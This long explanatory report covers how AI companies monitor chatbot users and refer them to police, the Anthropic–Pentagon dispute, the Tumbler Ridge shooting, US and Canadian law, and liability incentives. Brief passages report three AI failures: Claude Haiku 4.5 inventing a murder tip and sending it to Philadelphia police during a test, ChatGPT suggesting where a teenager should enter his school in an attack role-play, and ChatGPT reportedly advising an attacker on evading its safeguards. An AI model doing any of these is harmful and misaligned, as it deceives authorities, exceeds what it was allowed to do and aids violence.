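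Anthropic could not have enforced its clause anyway, because the limit existed only in the contract and the company could not see the department's prompts. The version of Claude built for national security customers recorded risk scores, but Anthropic had no access to them. If the department had broken the clause, Anthropic would probably have learned of it from a leak.

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two different laws. In August Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond before acting. She also found that the first law, which concerns sabotage by an "adversary", did not apply to a company that was merely insisting on contract terms. Her permanent injunction still stands.

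On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the designation under the second law by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the law covers risks from "any person" and that the majority held it requires no hostile motive. The judges also concluded that Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, not its public advocacy, had prompted the designation. As evidence of risk, they cited an occasion when Claude had declined to answer researchers at another agency. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the second law, like the first, required malicious intent.

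The American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for Democracy and Technology argued for supplier limits in the same court, saying that "US law is inadequate to protect Americans from this surveillance", according to MLex (2026). If they are right, "all lawful uses" includes most of what they fear, such as the search of the church hall. Another argument for supplier limits is that a supplier knows its model's failings better than its customers do.

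Hegseth objected that the president and the American people should decide how the armed forces operate, "not unelected tech executives". One of his officials said that Anthropic had offered to consider exceptions if the department phoned for permission in real time, which could have left a company employee deciding whether a military operation went ahead. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier keeping control over lawful military uses of a product that a mission depends on.

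The objection is right about who should make the rules. Nobody elected Anthropic's directors, and a company can trade a limit away for a larger contract, as Anthropic did with most of its own. But declining to sell did not give Anthropic a veto, because the department could turn to another supplier, and did. This reply is less convincing when one model is much better than its rivals or already built into the customer's operations. Hegseth told Anthropic that Claude had "exquisite capabilities".

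In October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the judges to rehear it, because since 2018 the court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases. For now the exclusion remains in force. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* suggests that the government could use the same power against other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its needs. A company that wants defence contracts now has good reason to accept "all lawful uses" and let Congress set the limits.

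## How do AI companies monitor users and decide whom to report?

Anthropic and OpenAI both monitor their users, though Anthropic would not let the US military use Claude for mass monitoring of Americans. Each company writes its own standard for whom to ban and whom to report to the police. In June 2025 OpenAI decided not to report a user who killed eight people the following February. It now makes more than 200 referrals a quarter, but has not published how many led to an arrest or were mistaken.

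### From a flag to a ban

If a man who has just lost his job tells ChatGPT over several evenings that his old supervisor deserves to die, software picks this up first. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), the company uses classifiers, reasoning models, lists of blocked terms, and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known files. These tools look for breaches of OpenAI's usage policies, which forbid much that is legal, and for patterns across conversations, since each message may seem harmless alone. ChatGPT itself can draw on what OpenAI calls "safety summaries", which carry warning signs from one chat into later ones.

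A trained employee then reads the flagged message and the surrounding conversation. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, pass it on for closer investigation, or find that the man broke the rules. If the breach is serious enough, OpenAI closes all his accounts and tries to stop him from opening a new one. He can appeal to the company.

In October 2026, OpenAI announced milder measures. ChatGPT will be able to end a chat automatically if the user seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may pause the account if this happens several times (The Next Web, *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks*, 2026). A user who asks for sexual images of children now sees a warning and loses access for 24 hours.

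OpenAI doesn't promise to tell users why it acts against them. Its *Transparency and content moderation* says only that it "may notify" them of its reasons. OpenAI does promise to tell users about government demands for their data, which includes requests from the police, but its descriptions of the referral process contain no similar promise. Since July 2026, parents with linked accounts have received an alert if OpenAI closes a teenager's account over violence. Yeni Şafak's *Study warns ChatGPT for Teens poses 'unacceptable risk' to children* reports that outside testers found other alerts to parents did not arrive even after an hour of talk about suicide or self-harm. OpenAI replied that much of the testing may have taken place before the controls were fully active.

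Anthropic's process looks similar from outside the company. Investigators in the Florida case wrote that it begins with software that searches for key phrases and threatening content. The company can slow, suspend or close an account without warning, according to *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, an analysis by ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms.

The companies keep flagged conversations longer than ordinary ones. Under terms published in 2025, Anthropic removed chats within 30 days of a user deleting them, but could keep flagged conversations for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven. It revised its privacy policy in September 2026, so these periods may have changed. OpenAI's description of its review process gives no retention period for flagged conversations.

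### The standard for calling the police

If the man's messages suggest that he might really attack his supervisor, OpenAI investigates further, using what it calls structured criteria and sometimes consulting mental health experts. Legal specialists make the final judgement, according to Brian Fishman, who heads strategic risks policy at OpenAI. He was testifying to the British public inquiry into the 2024 murder of three girls in Southport, and HeadTopics' *Southport Inquiry* summarises his evidence second-hand.

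OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", even if the user has not mentioned a target, a weapon or a time. This rule is broader than the one in OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), under which the company "may refer" cases involving "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others". In 2025 OpenAI also said it was not referring people at risk of harming themselves, out of respect for their privacy.

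Anthropic's privacy policy lets it share data with the police when it believes in good faith that this is "reasonably necessary" to "prevent serious harm to any person or to property" (Constantin 2026, *Florida woman arrested after Anthropic reported her Claude chat to police*). The harm need not be imminent, and it can be to property alone. That is what the policy allows, but in practice staff may report only much graver cases. When the police request data in an emergency, Anthropic applies a narrower test, which requires a danger of death or serious physical injury. Under these rules, it could volunteer information that it would refuse to give an officer who made an emergency request without a court order.

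Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's standard for reporting users resembles probable cause, which concerns evidence of a crime. Their reviewers try to predict crimes, and a man with a grudge may not have broken any law.

### Business customers and developers

Anthropic's usage policy also covers apps that other companies build on Claude, so an app's users can lose access because its developer broke the rules. However, the AI company usually knows who the developer is but not who is typing. If a pupil using a tutoring app threatened a teacher, the company could cut off the app but would probably need the developer's help to identify the pupil.

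Some of the work of reporting is moving to developers. OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* (November 2026) gives them practical guidance. The Indian Express' *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT* (2026) explains that the guidance includes registering so that they can report abusive images themselves to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearing house for such reports.

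Business terms can also limit what reviewers see. In 2025 both companies generally kept developers' prompts for up to 30 days to check for misuse, but some large customers could arrange for them to store nothing. Under such an arrangement, software can still block a message as it arrives, but a reviewer can't read the conversation later.

### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025 OpenAI's software flagged the account of a Canadian user who had described gun violence over several days. Some of the employees who discussed her messages took them as a sign of real danger and wanted to alert the police, according to Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*, which relays an investigation by the *Wall Street Journal*. OpenAI's leaders decided against it and closed her account without telling anyone outside the company.

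On 10 February 2026 the same user, now 18, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town in British Columbia, and then herself. About 25 others were hurt, according to police figures in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). OpenAI contacted the police only after the attack.

Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, summoned OpenAI's leaders to Ottawa on 24 February and was disappointed by the meeting. Two days later the company's vice president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), wrote to him that reviewers had not seen the "credible and imminent planning" that OpenAI then required. She said the company had since made its criteria more flexible and would refer the account to the police if it discovered it today. She also promised a direct contact for Canadian police and periodic checks on how sensitive the detection software is.

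The letter reveals two other failures. First, the user opened a second account after the ban, and OpenAI's system for catching banned users who return missed it. The company found the account only when the user's name became public. Second, O'Leary dates the work on the new criteria to "several months" before her letter, and so before the attack, but she does not mention any review of accounts OpenAI had already closed for violence. Since the company now thinks it would refer this user's first account, such a review might have alerted the police in time. Nobody knows whether they would have prevented the shooting.

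The decision was one of several that divided OpenAI's staff. At a meeting in summer 2025, they reviewed about ten cases to settle what the company should report. Investigators wanted far more referrals than the 15 to 30 it typically made each year. The legal team, reportedly echoing Sam Altman, argued for more privacy. OpenAI has also said that unannounced police visits can distress young people and their families.

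OpenAI reported a high-school student in Tennessee who seemed to be using ChatGPT to plan a shooting. It did not report a teenager in Texas who spent hours role-playing an attack on his own school and uploaded photographs of himself with a gun and a map of the building. ChatGPT took part in the role-play and suggested where he should enter the school. The teenager has not committed any violence that OpenAI's employees know of.

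Going by published descriptions, the Texas teenager's messages were more alarming than the Tumbler Ridge attacker's. A rule strict enough to catch the attacker would probably have sent police to the teenager's home too. This is why Michael Geist, a Canadian law professor, was reluctant to condemn OpenAI. In BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*, he said the company's approach "sounds quite reasonable" and the case for reporting the attacker rested on hindsight.

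### The diary and other referrals

By contrast, Anthropic did report the Florida woman who called Claude her diary. The day after her threat against the sheriff's office, she allegedly mentioned a new gun. Given a named target and talk of a weapon, the decision to report her is easy to defend, especially after Tumbler Ridge.

The felony charge against her is harder to assess. According to Tom's Hardware, Florida law covers written threats of a mass shooting that someone sends or posts "in any manner in which it may be viewed by another person". The woman was writing to software, and Anthropic's reviewers are the only people known to have viewed her words before the police did. If a court accepts that this is enough, the company's monitoring will have helped turn a private outburst into a crime. The case also went to a detective from the sheriff's office she had allegedly threatened.

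Other referrals have become public since August 2026:

- In San Antonio, the FBI alerted police to messages in an Anthropic chat on 11 August about shooting at a nearby elementary school. They arrested a 22-year-old man.
- In San Francisco, a user threatened Anthropic's own chief executive, Dario Amodei, in a Claude chat on 14 August and said he had bought a rifle. Anthropic told the police, who did not arrest him.
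- In Palm Beach County, Florida, a man pleaded guilty in August after OpenAI reported a message from March about killing his former girlfriend. He received eight years' probation.
- In Brazil, a 36-year-old farmer left custody on 13 August after 54 days. He had allegedly discussed killing his eight-year-old son and attacking police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's justice ministry.

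*OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) describes the Brazilian case. The farmer's lawyer denies his client's guilt and argues that OpenAI gave investigators only what the farmer typed, without ChatGPT's replies. If so, investigators could not tell whether the chatbot had encouraged him, as it did the Texas teenager. A company has an interest in leaving out replies that make its product look bad, and nobody outside the company checks what goes into a referral.

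### The arithmetic of false positives

People planning serious violence are so rare that even an excellent classifier will mostly flag harmless users. Suppose 900 of a company's 900 million users are planning serious violence, and its classifier catches 90 per cent of them and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of everyone else. It would flag 810 dangerous people and about 900,000 harmless ones, so only about one flag in 1,100 would be right.

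If a share p of users is dangerous, and a classifier flags a share s of them and a share f of everyone else, then the share of flags that are correct is ps / (ps + (1 − p)f). When p is one in a million, that share depends almost entirely on f. For half the flags to be correct, the classifier could wrongly flag no more than about one harmless user in a million.

| Assumptions | Dangerous people flagged | Harmless people flagged | Flags that are right |
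|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 810 | 900,000 | 1 in 1,100 |
| Half as many wrong flags | 810 | 450,000 | 1 in 560 |
| More sensitive: catches 99%, wrongly flags 1% | 891 | 9,000,000 | 1 in 10,100 |
| Dangerous users ten times rarer | 81 | 900,000 | 1 in 11,100 |

The more sensitive setting finds 81 more dangerous people but also produces eight million more false positives. OpenAI faces this tradeoff whenever it checks its thresholds, which O'Leary promised Canada it would do.

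Human reviewers can remove most of these false positives because they can see that a threat is a line from a screenplay or an angry joke. At ten minutes a flag, reading all 900,000 or so would take about 150,000 hours, a year's work for around 83 people, which a large AI company can afford. But reviewers also have to be extremely accurate. If they reported 90 per cent of the dangerous people flagged and 1 per cent of the harmless ones, the police would receive 729 correct reports and 9,000 mistaken ones. If they reported only one harmless person in 10,000, the police would receive 90 mistaken reports, but reviewers that cautious would probably miss more of the dangerous people.

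Review can't help with the 90 dangerous people the classifier never flagged. Reviewers also can't easily check anything outside the chat, such as whether the man with a grudge owns a gun, or whether he says the same thing to his wife every time he loses a job. They read the same words that triggered the software, so a detailed fantasy may mislead both. The police can find out more, but for a harmless person, a police visit is much of the harm of being reported. Mike Zajko, a sociologist at the University of British Columbia, also doubts that officers have the expertise to judge much of this material, some of which comes from people who are mentally ill.

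Companies also get little feedback on their mistakes. They will eventually learn from the news if they failed to report an attacker, but when they report someone and no attack follows, they cannot easily tell whether the report was wrong or the police prevented an attack.

Better software helps up to a point. In early tests, OpenAI's new classifier for images of child sexual abuse flagged 48 per cent fewer images while finding just as many abusive ones. But a reviewer can often confirm that offence by looking at the image, because the image is itself the offence, whereas a violent message is only weak evidence of what its writer will do next.

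### What the published figures leave out

US law requires OpenAI to report child abuse material once it knows of it, and the company publishes a count of these reports. It sent 126,597 to NCMEC in the first half of 2026. On the same page, OpenAI publishes the number of requests it receives from governments, but not the number of violent users it refers on its own initiative. It disclosed that number in a blog post on 30 October, but only as "over 200" for the third quarter.

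Rijo points out that the post does not break the referrals down by country or type of threat, or give the number of arrests or an earlier figure for comparison. If the old total of 15 to 30 a year is right, OpenAI now reports people at more than 25 times the previous rate. Its looser criteria must account for some of the increase, but growth in users, better detection or more violent talk could also have contributed.

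OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months, starting in early 2027, with "relevant data". It has not committed to publishing bans, error rates or referrals by country. To judge the system, an outsider would need to know how many users the software flagged, how many of them a person reviewed, how many the company reported, and what the police concluded. The police may not tell the company what they concluded, but OpenAI could ask and publish the answers it gets.

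Anthropic's report on government requests leaves out the company's referrals too. The three known cases from August and September 2026 became public through regional news reports and court records. Cases that end in a felony charge are much more likely to surface this way than cases in which officers visit, find nothing and leave. The public therefore sees the referrals that look most justified.

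### What companies gain and lose by reporting

Bad publicity has pushed OpenAI both to report fewer users and to report more. When it disclosed in August 2025 that it might report users to the police, Al-Sibai wrote in Futurism that people were "incensed". Six months later, ministers and grieving families were angry that it had reported too little. Anger about too little reporting will probably have the more lasting effect, because the victims of a missed attack are visible, while people whom police questioned for no good reason usually want to keep quiet about it.

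Liability now also gives companies a reason to report users. Families of the Tumbler Ridge victims have filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI for failing to act, and no comparable set of lawsuits has followed a mistaken referral.

Government agencies also fear missing an attacker, but they face more resistance when they overreach. For example, Justice Department lawyers check the FBI's searches for information about Americans. AI companies have their own privacy rules for reviewers, but no outside lawyer checks whether a reviewer had good reason to report someone. An agency that opens a doubtful case must also spend its own staff's time on it, whereas a company that has paid for enough reviewers to find such a case can pass it to the police with almost no further work.

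Commercial interests restrain companies in a way they don't restrain governments. People can leave a chatbot they don't trust, and OpenAI sells the same privacy its lawyers defended in 2025. But a company that keeps conversations to improve its products can also scan them again later under new criteria. Large customers that negotiate for no storage avoid much of this monitoring, while ordinary users have the least bargaining power and are the easiest to monitor.

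A company also has less reason to look hard for its own errors than for its users' threats. On 9 October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that one of its models, Claude Haiku 4.5, had sent Philadelphia's police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. The model was making up tasks and carrying them out on randomly chosen web pages as part of an automated test. Its instructions prohibited creating accounts and submitting anything destructive, but not filling in forms. The model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the scene, though the page contained no description, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

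The police system marked the tip as spam, so no detective acted on it. Sending the tip was a malfunction, not a referral, since it concerned no user and no employee had approved it. The model sent it on 18 July, but Anthropic discovered the incidents only in late September, according to Geo News' *Anthropic discloses fake murder tip to police among new rogue AI incidents* (2026). The police called the delay "unacceptable". By comparison, four days passed between the woman's message and the felony charge in the Florida case. Anthropic has since cut off live internet access for all its internal tests until it confirms that its monitoring can reliably catch such behaviour.

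## What happens when the law requires companies to report users?

US law requires AI companies to report child sexual abuse material that they find on their services, but not to look for it. It does not require them to report a user who seems to be planning a murder. Since the Tumbler Ridge shooting, lawyers and politicians in the United States and Canada have argued over whether companies should have to. A duty to report threats would probably survive a Fourth Amendment challenge, but a duty to search for them could make the evidence unusable in court. Lawsuits may change what companies do before any statute does, because they expose companies to large costs for missing an attacker and almost none for reporting someone by mistake.

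### When a company's search becomes the government's

Under the private search doctrine, police may look without a warrant at what a company's staff have already seen. In *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), FedEx employees opened a damaged parcel, found bags of white powder inside a tube, and called the Drug Enforcement Administration. An agent took the bags out again and tested a trace of the powder. The Supreme Court held that he needed no warrant because the employees had already opened the parcel, so he learned almost nothing new by looking again, and the test could show only whether the powder was cocaine. An officer who goes further than the private searcher did generally needs a warrant.

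Appeals courts have since had to decide what a computer's search covers. In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), AOL's software matched one of four images attached to an email with a known abuse image. AOL forwarded the email unopened to NCMEC, the clearing house for such reports, where an analyst opened it and all four attachments. Neil Gorsuch, then an appeals judge, wrote that NCMEC was acting as part of the government, because Congress had given it duties and powers that no ordinary private body has. He also concluded that the analyst had gone beyond AOL's search, since the other three attachments could have contained anything.

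*United States v. Wilson* (2021) did not have that complication, because the police opened only the files that Google's software had matched. No Google employee had looked at Wilson's copies, though one had previously viewed identical images. The federal appeals court for the western states still ruled the search unlawful, because the officer learned what the pictures showed, while Google had reported only their category. Two other appeals courts had already disagreed, reasoning that a reliable match leaves nothing private to discover. In *United States v. Maher* (2024), the appeals court that covers New York agreed with *Wilson* that the search was unlawful, but admitted the evidence because the police had acted in good faith.

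These cases matter more for chatbots than for images, because a matched image is at least identical to one that a person has seen, whereas a classifier flags conversations that nobody has read. Under *Wilson* and *Maher*, police would need a warrant to open a conversation that software had referred on its own. If an OpenAI reviewer has already read the flagged passage, police can read it without a warrant, though they still need one for the rest of the user's history. Human review therefore protects users from mistaken referrals, but it also means that no judge has to approve police access to the passage.

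This assumes that the company searches on its own initiative. Judges look at whether the government knew of and encouraged the search, and whether the company searched to help the police or for its own reasons. Companies usually pass this test easily because they have commercial reasons to keep abuse off their services.

### Why the law demands reports but not searches

Under the federal reporting statute, a company must report child abuse material to NCMEC as soon as reasonably possible after it gains actual knowledge of it. A company with at least 100 million monthly users can be fined up to $850,000, and more for repeated violations. But the statute does not require companies to screen for the material or monitor accounts, as Van Dort explains in *Closing the Reporting Gap*. This protects prosecutions from the claim that the reporting duty makes companies government agents. In 2022 a federal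 appeals court rejected a defendant's claim of this kind about Yahoo and Facebook because no law had required them to investigate him.

A duty to search would weaken that answer. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), federal rules required private railways to drug-test their crews after serious accidents and allowed them to do so after lesser incidents. The Supreme Court treated even the optional tests as government searches, because regulators had removed the legal obstacles, encouraged the tests and claimed a right to the results. If Congress ordered AI companies to scan every chat for threats and send what they found to the police, the scans would look much more like government searches than the optional tests did, and no judge could find probable cause to search hundreds of millions of users.

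Congress could reply that the Court upheld the railway tests without warrants because they were meant to prevent accidents. Preventing shootings is also a safety purpose. But in *Ferguson v. City of Charleston* (2001), the Court refused to apply that reasoning to a public hospital that tested pregnant patients for cocaine and passed the results to the police. A scan that ends in a police report seems closer to the hospital's scheme. Defendants could then ask judges to exclude the conversations that the scans uncovered.

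If Congress required companies to report only threats they already know about, it would avoid this problem but create another. The duty would fall most heavily on the companies that monitor most, and a competitor could escape it by turning off its classifiers, since a company can't know about threats in chats it never examines.

### What companies may disclose already

The Stored Communications Act generally bars providers from disclosing the content of their users' messages. A provider may do so with a user's consent, or when necessary to run the service or protect its rights and property. It may also send child abuse reports to NCMEC, and it may give the police a message that it came across inadvertently and that seems to concern a crime. That last exception is a poor fit for a company that scans for such messages.

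The important exception for violent threats lets a provider disclose content if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay. The exception permits reports but does not require them, so OpenAI broke no US or Canadian law by staying silent in June 2025, according to Van Dort. The exception also limits what a company can volunteer. A user who fantasises about violence for days without mentioning a time or place may not present an emergency, and a threat to property alone never does. Anthropic's policy, which covers serious harm to property, must therefore rest on some other ground, such as users' agreement to its terms.

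The Act may not cover chatbots. OpenAI relied on it, among other laws, to keep the Tumbler Ridge attacker's conversations sealed in lawsuits against the company. On 3 December 2026 Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley, in San Francisco, ruled that OpenAI had failed to show that the Act applies to ChatGPT, according to CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT conversations* (2026). Her ruling was about sealing court records, and another judge could still accept Pfefferkorn's argument that the Act does apply. If judges reject that argument, federal law would no longer stop a company from handing any conversation to the police, emergency or not. Users would have only the company's promises and any protection under state law.

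### Canada's Bill C-34

The Canadian government introduced the Safe Social Media Act, Bill C-34, on 10 June 2026. It would create a Digital Safety Commission to regulate large social networks and AI chatbots. Clause 17 of the House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) would require the commission to issue guidelines on when a company "should" notify the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), but the bill would not require companies to report dangerous users. The guidelines would apply when there are "reasonable grounds to suspect that there is a risk" that someone will kill or seriously injure another person. Canadian courts treat suspicion as a lower standard than belief, and suspecting a risk of harm is easier than suspecting that harm will occur. The guidelines could therefore cover many more users than OpenAI's own test, which requires an imminent and credible risk.

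Each chatbot company would also have to file a digital safety plan disclosing the criteria it uses, "if any", for deciding when to notify the police, how many times it did so, and which forces it notified. A version of the plan must be public. OpenAI would then have to give an exact figure for its referrals, where it now says "over 200". But a company could omit confidential technical or commercial information from the public version, and might claim that its criteria qualify. The bill would not require companies to report how many referrals turned out to be mistaken.

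The bill goes further on crisis intervention. If a user expresses suicidal thoughts or an intention to kill or seriously hurt someone, the chatbot must immediately end the conversation and direct the user to a crisis service staffed by people. Under Clause 12, companies need not proactively search for harmful content, but a chatbot can hardly interrupt a threat unless software checks every message for threats. The bill exempts private messages on social networks from its duties but has no equivalent exemption for chatbots. In practice, it seems to require automated monitoring of conversations, but not that an employee read them or that anyone call the police.

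*Bill C-34* (2026), the Department of Justice Canada's statement on how the bill affects rights under the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, lists freedom of expression and protection against unreasonable search among the rights at stake. The department stresses that the statement is not a legal opinion on whether the bill is constitutional. The protection against search applies to intrusions by the state, so it mostly doesn't cover a company's voluntary scanning, but a scan Parliament requires would be easier to challenge.

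The House of Commons debated the bill over several days in October. The heritage committee then planned at least 16 hours of hearings from mid-November (Geist, *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, 2026). By 5 December one day of public testimony remained, and the committee expected to turn to amendments in the new year (MediaPolicy.ca, *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments*, 2026). The bill must then pass the House and the Senate (CityNews, *Experts cite child suicide, trafficking*, 2026). Supporters and critics have mostly argued about a ban on social media accounts for under-16s and the definition of hate speech, so the clauses on notifying the police may receive little scrutiny. After the bill passes, the government must still set up the commission before anyone can write the guidelines.

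### Should reporting be mandatory?

Two weeks after the shooting, Owen and Hayes (2026), in *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, urged Canadian ministers to bring chatbots under an online harms law. Van Dort would go further and require companies to report serious threats. At present, users' privacy and the safety of people around them depend on which chatbot they use. A legal threshold for reporting would apply to every company, and legislators would have to defend it in public. The European Union's Digital Services Act already requires companies that host users' content to tell the authorities about suspected crimes that threaten life, though it is unsettled whether a chatbot counts as a hosting service.

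Michael Geist objected on privacy grounds in March, arguing in *Why the Online Harms Act is the Wrong Way* (Geist, 2026) that a prompt is no more public than an email, a text message or a search query. After wide criticism of a 2021 proposal for monitoring and rapid police reports, the bill that preceded C-34 exempted private messages and did not require proactive searches. Geist preferred a law that made companies disclose their safety policies and how they enforce them. C-34 follows this advice on reporting, but its interruption rule covers the private exchanges that he wanted to leave alone.

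One answer to Geist is that an email provider only carries a message, whereas a chatbot replies to it, as ChatGPT did in the Texas teenager's role-play. This difference is a good reason to regulate what chatbots write but a weaker reason to report what users write, since a company can make its chatbot refuse without telling the police.

Robert Diab, a law professor in British Columbia, doubts that companies can judge threats well enough. Canadian law already requires doctors to report suspected child abuse and banks to report suspicious payments, but they have more information than a chat provides. In *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?*, Diab points out that the police knew far more about the Tumbler Ridge attacker than OpenAI did. Officers had made several mental-health calls to her home, and had seized guns from the household and later returned them. He expects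 that a legal duty to report would overwhelm the police with ambiguous reports and deter people from discussing difficult feelings with a chatbot. The reporting threshold would determine how many reports police receive. They could manage two hundred referrals a quarter spread over several countries, but not tens of thousands.

Van Dort and Diab both consider an independent body that would receive reports and decide which ones the police should see. Van Dort proposes a tipline modelled on NCMEC, with experts to judge the hard cases. Diab compares such a body to the Canadian agency that screens banks' reports of suspicious payments. He accepts that it could reduce over-reporting, but objects that it would still depend on companies scanning everyone's conversations and would still judge people from fragments of text. It could partly address the second problem by asking the police whether a person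 has guns or a history of violence before deciding, which no company can do. It would need strict logs of those checks, since it would be looking up many harmless people.

In the United States, *Ackerman* would also limit what the body could do. If Congress created it to screen reports for the police, judges would probably treat it as part of the government. Its experts could read what a company's reviewers had already read, but could read more of the conversation only with a warrant or in an emergency, even though the rest might clear the user.

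### How liability moves the threshold

A company that stays silent about a dangerous user may face lawsuits, fines and terrible publicity. Call that cost L. If it reports a harmless one, it bears a smaller cost C, such as a complaint or a lost customer. When its reviewers think that a user is dangerous with probability p, silence costs pL on average and reporting costs (1 − p)C. Reporting is cheaper when pL is greater than (1 − p)C, which rearranges to

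p > C / (C + L)

With L = 9 and C = 1, the company reports anyone who seems more than 10 per cent likely to be dangerous. With L = 90, the threshold falls to about 1.1 per cent. Suppose reviewers accurately judge the risks of 2,500 worrying accounts, putting 100 users at 20 per cent, 400 at 5 per cent and 2,000 at 2 per cent.

| Cost of a missed danger (L) | Cost of a wrong report (C) | Threshold | Dangerous people reported | Harmless people reported |
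|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 10% | 20 | 80 |
| 24 | 1 | 4% | 40 | 460 |
| 90 | 1 | 1.1% | 80 | 2,420 |
| 90 | 10 | 10% | 20 | 80 |

Raising L from 9 to 90 while C stays at 1 leads to reports on 60 more dangerous people and 2,340 more harmless ones, or 39 harmless people for each dangerous one. Some people would accept that ratio to prevent a school shooting, but C leaves out most of the harm of a mistaken report, which falls on the police and on people who rarely sue. Legal immunity for good-faith reports, which companies would surely request, would lower C further.

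The company also benefits from reporting even when the report achieves nothing. Suppose that police can stop only one in ten of the dangerous people reported to them. With L = 90 and C = 1, a report about a dangerous person then prevents an average loss of 9, so the public would want a threshold of 10 per cent. The company can tell a court that it warned the police, whatever they did next, so its threshold may stay near 1 per cent.

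A mandatory threshold would not remove this imbalance if the law punished only failures to report. A company required to report anyone whose estimated risk was above 10 per cent would probably also report people at 5 per cent, in case a court later disagreed with its estimate. C-34's opponents make a similar argument. The Epoch Times' *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* warns that vague duties and penalties of up to 3 per cent of global revenue will push companies to over-comply. A law firm's overview on Mondaq puts the maximum fine for offences at 5 per cent or 20 million dollars, whichever is greater. The bill does not require companies to notify the police, so failing to do so should not in itself bring a fine. But a judge in a negligence case could treat the commission's guidelines as evidence of what a careful company would have done.

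One possible remedy is to make wrong reports cost a company ten times as much, which returns its threshold to 10 per cent (last row of the table). Legislators could do this with penalties for careless referrals, or less directly by making companies publish how many of their referrals the police found baseless.

### The lawsuits against OpenAI

British Columbia's lawsuit is a direct attempt to raise L. The province and the Tumbler Ridge school district sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in a federal court in San Francisco on 21 September 2026, alleging negligence, a defective product and aiding and abetting a mass shooting. They want compensation, including the cost of a new secondary school, and a court order to prevent a repeat. "One telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy," according to the complaint, quoted in Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI*.

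The plaintiffs have to show that OpenAI owed the victims a duty to make that call. American law generally doesn't require anyone to warn of a danger that somebody else poses. The best-known exception is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), in which California's highest court held that a therapist must take reasonable care to protect a person whom a patient threatens to kill. California later limited therapists' liability to serious threats against reasonably identifiable victims. OpenAI isn't a therapist, and causation is uncertain, given how much the police already knew. But the company has conceded that it would report the account today, and Altman apologised to the town in April.

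Victims' families, who are suing separately, allege that OpenAI kept quiet because "reporting one case would mean reporting thousands", according to Gulf News' *British Columbia sues OpenAI over Canada school shooting*. The allegation is unproven. If it is true, OpenAI's leaders had noticed, as the table shows, that a threshold low enough to include one ambiguous user also includes many others.

OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the families' cases, arguing that they belong in British Columbia. The province argued in November that its own case must stay in California because the chat logs and OpenAI's internal review records are there (Capriel, 2026, *British Columbia Says OpenAI Shooting Suit Must Stay In US*). Gulf News notes that a Canadian court would probably award much less. If a Californian jury might award ten times as much, the choice of court could by itself move a company from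 the table's first row to its third.

Judge Corley's December order requires the release of the attacker's conversations, with narrow redactions for material such as advice on making weapons. She called ChatGPT's responses to the attacker "a central issue in these cases". Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT logs secret* cites a *Mother Jones* report that ChatGPT had advised the attacker on getting around its own safeguards. If the plaintiffs win mainly because of what ChatGPT told the attacker, companies will have more reason to fix their chatbots than to report more people.

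Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 1 June 2026, the first such suit by a US state. NPR's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged safety lapses* (2026) reports that the state accuses ChatGPT of encouraging suicides, addicting children and helping mass shooters, including the gunman who killed two people at Florida State University in April 2025. The ten counts include deceptive trade practices, negligence, product liability and public nuisance, according to Engadget's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged 'exploitation of users'* (2026). OpenAI says ChatGPT gave the gunman only widely available factual information and did not encourage him. Uthmeier is also running a criminal investigation.

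On 28 September, Uthmeier asked the state court in Highlands County for a temporary order barring OpenAI from developing new models without safety guardrails (WLRN, *Uthmeier seeks halt to OpenAI development*, 2026). Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech*, a later account of the state's campaign, mentions no ruling on the request.

Uthmeier also wants OpenAI to alert the police when users seek information about committing violence, according to WGCU's *Florida Attorney General Uthmeier says state files suit against OpenAI* (2026). The threat of damages probably wouldn't make OpenAI an agent of the state, but a court order to search for such users might, under *Skinner*. The people OpenAI reported could then ask judges to exclude their conversations from evidence at trial.

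## How can someone who was monitored challenge it?

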